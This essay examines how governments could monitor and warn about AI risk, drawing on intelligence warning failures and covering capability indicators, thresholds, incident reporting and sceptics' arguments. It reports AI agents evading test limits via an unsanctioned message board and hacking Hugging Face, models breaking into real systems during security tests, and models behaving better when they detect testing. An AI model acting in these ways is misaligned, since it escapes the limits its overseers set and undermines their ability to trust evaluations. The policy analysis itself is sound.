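Congress is considering stronger arrangements. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

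In September 2026, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could carry a warning from one government to the other, but someone would first have to notice the incident.

### DeepSeek and the officials who were surprised

Access to American companies would not have helped with one of the best-known recent surprises, the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. The model competed with leading American ones even though US export controls had limited China's supply of advanced chips. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) call this a shock to American policymakers but not to most AI researchers. Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the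 progress as it happened.

They give two explanations. Officials did not talk often enough to researchers in universities and industry, who had a more accurate picture. China watchers also failed to imagine that engineers short of good chips would tailor their software to the chips they had. That technique was decades old but had fallen out of favour while computing power kept getting cheaper.

The diagnosis is plausible, though hindsight makes the signs look easier to spot than they were. The same public sources must also have contained signs of many projects that came to little, the kind of noise that Wohlstetter described. The second explanation suggests a more practical remedy. Langan Riekhof and Lin want scientists and engineers to work under a rival's constraints and experiment with what they could build. An American team that had tried to train a good model on restricted chips might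 have found some of DeepSeek's methods. Shlomo Kashi's class of naval officers did something similar with three questions about Iranian missiles.

They also want leaders to have a devil's advocate of their own. The Israeli control department and the CIA Red Cell mostly challenge what analysts think. A policy devil's advocate would challenge leaders who had no plan for an event they considered unlikely, and would at least get them to write one. Such a plan would have helped American officials when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The experiments on assigned dissent suggest that leaders would find it easy to discount this advocate, but a contingency plan is useful even if the leader never agrees with the advocate.

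Langan Riekhof and Lin add that inquiries focus on warning failures, which lets policymakers deflect blame for their own inaction. They want reviews to examine why leaders did not heed warnings and what harm the inaction caused.

### The proposed office for capability surprise

A Pentagon advisory panel had reached a similar conclusion 17 years earlier. The Defense Science Board (2009) studied "capability surprise", which can come from a scientific breakthrough, the rapid deployment of a known technology or a new use for an old one. Some surprises, such as attacks on computer networks, were already clear from the evidence but expensive to prepare for. Many more were hidden among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. The board thought the biggest problem in both cases was deciding which possibilities to act on, and that the Pentagon had no systematic way to do so.

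It proposed a Capability Assessment, Warning and Response Office that would warn senior leaders of high-risk technologies "with options and recommendations for addressing them". The office would have gone further than an ordinary warning unit, because it would have had to put its estimate of a danger and the possible measures against it in the same paper, which apparently nobody did before the invasion of Kuwait.

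The Pentagon appears never to have opened an office with that name. The plan also relied on the national warning office to supply an intelligence cell, and the United States abolished the post of head of that office two years later. The board had said its plan would need support from the highest level, but there is little evidence that it received any.

AI fits both of the board's categories. Governments have plenty of evidence that the misuse of AI in computer attacks is a danger, but a future model's abilities may surprise even its developers. The bodies that monitor AI risk in 2026 mostly estimate the danger. Nobody has clearly given them the board's other task of matching each danger with measures and costs.

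### Indicators without a past catastrophe

AI monitors have better measurements than Grabo had, but a poorer idea of what the changes they measure are leading up to. Their most useful indicator may be the length of the computer security tasks that models can complete without help. Woollacott reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) that the institute found this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. This raised the growth rate from about 2.8 times a year to more than five times, and the strongest models since February have improved even faster.

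A second indicator is the lag between closed and open models, which measures how much time defenders have. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run it and the developer cannot withdraw it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model today may therefore be freely available within half a year, unless developers remove it first.

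Incidents and near misses are a third source, but governments may not hear about them. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to get around the limits of a test, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to such events. The government answered that October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that it would look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses.

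All these indicators have the old weakness of being better evidence of capability than of what will happen. A criminal still has to decide to use a model for an attack. To assess the risk of losing human control, testers also need to know what a model tends to do when unrestrained. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one. AI monitors also have no past catastrophe to work backwards from, unlike the people who compiled military lists.

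### Thresholds, challengers and replies

AI companies set most of the thresholds that matter. Their safety policies name abilities that would require stronger protections, but a company can change its policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient. The Defense Warning Network has preset thresholds, but neither the British nor the American government is known to have published a level of AI capability at which it would take a particular measure.

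The decision rule for warnings is hard to apply to the conclusion Burnham read out. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun control. This wording could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, which justify very different measures. A rough probability range would have been more useful, even one clearly labelled as a judgement.

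AI monitors also need challengers who argue in both directions. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to take jobs at a safety institute, just as the members of Richard Pipes's team were already worried about Soviet weapons. But testers who rely on companies for access have a reason to be lenient with them. Challengers should therefore answer a major warning with a written case that progress will slow or that existing defences will hold, and a reassuring test result with a case that the testers missed something. Sincere challengers should be easier to find than in an intelligence agency because experts already disagree about AI in public.

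Burnham replied to the letter unusually quickly. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, covering human oversight and the disclosure of risks. Burnham was already receptive, having spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, which fits Dahl's finding about receptive leaders.

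Little in the reply would bind companies soon. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing of advanced models and warned that British rules could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had recommended in July that Britain create a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. The group described the AI Security Institute as disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

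Nobody had to answer the institute's letter, and a less interested prime minister could have ignored it. Robert Gates in 1992 and Amos Yadlin in 2008 required written replies to certain warnings. A similar rule for AI would have to cover companies as well as ministers, because a company usually decides whether to release a model. In October, Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, could only urge developers to listen when their own scientists warned of serious dangers.

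### Forecasts with dates and warnings with conditions

Some warnings about AI have already gone unconfirmed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it for spam and disinformation. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the warning hype, but it could also have been early, since machine-written spam became common once later models wrote better. The delay may also have helped prevent misuse, though nobody can show that it did.

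Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to judge. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the remark in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. If "high" means 30% and his estimate was exactly right, there was still a 70% chance that three years would pass without a takeover. That outcome should therefore lower confidence in him only a little. But if no takeover has happened by December 2029, many people will conclude that he was wrong.

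Forecasts of an AI takeover also cannot build up a good record. A government usually survives a surprise attack and can reward whoever predicted it, but there may be no government left after a takeover. As long as officials are still in charge and able to review past warnings of takeover, they will find that none has been confirmed.

A monitor can tie its warning to a measured ability instead. Suppose models can now complete computer attacks that would take an expert a day. The monitor thinks that criminals without expert help could shut down a hospital network once models can complete attacks that would take an expert a five-day working week. Going from one day to five takes about 2.3 doublings. Models would reach that level in about 19 months if the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every eight months, or in about a year if it doubles every five. The monitor can publish the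 level, the reasoning and the expected date, then revise the date every time it tests a new model.

This kind of warning holds up better through a quiet period. If progress slows, the expected date moves back and the warning still stands. If models reach the level on schedule, the monitor was right about something leaders can check, even if no attack has followed. But if the ability becomes common and hospitals remain safe for years, the warning should lose credibility, because the link it assumed between ability and harm was probably wrong. A monitor could avoid that conclusion by quietly raising the threshold, so it should state in advance what would change its mind.

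Dated forecasts are still useful, because leaders need to know when a decision will come too late. The National Cyber Security Centre has told Britain to be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. That date gives hospitals and power companies a deadline for preparations that would be sensible anyway. Christiano's forecast is much harder to turn into a plan, though it may persuade people who wouldn't read a graph of doubling times. A monitoring body would do best to issue conditional warnings and leave unconditional dated forecasts to individuals, whose mistakes would harm it less than its own.

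### Where the comparison with intelligence fails

Intelligence units could go for decades without an event that tested their main warning, while bodies that monitor AI risk get partial confirmation of theirs every few months. Besides the OpenAI case, Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. Burnham told MPs there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

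A series of small incidents increases a monitor's influence and makes the cry-wolf problem less serious than it was for the Watch Committee, but the incidents can seem to confirm more than they do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which testers had told the models they were in a simulation, while a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment. This is strong evidence that models can do real damage by accident and that test environments can fail to contain them, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to take power. Frequent incidents may also make people complacent, as the repeated Egyptian exercises did before 1973.

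The monitors' dependence on companies has no close parallel in earlier warning work. Cooperation from the companies gives monitors a great advantage, because they can inspect AI systems before deployment, which American analysts could never do with Soviet weapons. But an AI company can end the inspections by withdrawing its cooperation, whereas the American analysts did not depend on Soviet cooperation. The companies are also a main source of warnings about their own products. Experts move between the two sides as well. Onwurah objected in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to keep chairing a public research agency while working for Anthropic.

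AI also changes faster than armies did. Grabo could use a chronology from one crisis to interpret the next because armies changed slowly. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it would grow about twelvefold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start. An annual report can be out of date before ministers discuss it, and a harmless test result from last year is weak evidence about this year's model. The 17 days without access in the autumn hardly affected the institute's view of the long-term trend, but a company could have released a model in that time without a British test.

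The intelligence record applies best to what happens after someone detects a danger. AI monitors can also write vague warnings, lose a senior supporter, or convince a leader who then decides that no response is worth its drawbacks, as American officials did in 1990. Advice on reading an enemy's preparations applies less well, because nobody plans an AI accident and its causes may be spread among several companies that each see only their own part.

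### The view that the warnings are overstated

Many informed people think the current alarm goes too far. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new abilities spread through an economy slowly, because people and organisations take years to adopt them. They think this leaves time to find and correct problems, and that measures designed for a sudden takeover could do more harm than good. Sceptics can add that the break-ins of 2026 happened in security tests, where people had told the models to attack something, and that a doubling time measured on set tasks may not hold for other work.

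AI companies may also have commercial motives for their warnings. Calling a product dangerously powerful advertises it, and strict rules may suit large developers that can afford to comply. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argued that governments should take Anthropic's September warning seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. These possible motives are a good reason to want monitors that do not depend on the companies. They do not show that the warnings are false, and the AI Security Institute has no product to sell.

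The best reply to the sceptics is that some precautions are justified even if a takeover is unlikely. If compulsory incident reporting costs 1 and would help avert a loss of 100, a 1% chance of that loss is enough to justify it. A halt to development that costs 40 and averts the same loss would need a 40% chance. The sceptics' doubts therefore greatly weaken the case for a halt but hardly affect the case for reporting. Even sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor favour gathering more evidence about how AI fails.

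De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This claim is narrower and harder to dismiss, and slow adoption would not refute it, because a model can escape from a test before any customer has used it. A sceptic would need test results showing that the techniques keep working as models improve, and the institute can produce those only while companies give it access.

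Reynolds's objection has more force against measures that impose little burden, because it concerns a harm that the example leaves out. If developers responded to a British testing law by keeping their best models out of the country, Britain would lose both the use of those models and the chance to examine them. The likelihood of this depends largely on US policy, since most of the leading developers outside China are American. A US law requiring domestic testing would remove much of their reason to avoid Britain, though British testers would still need a right to see the results.
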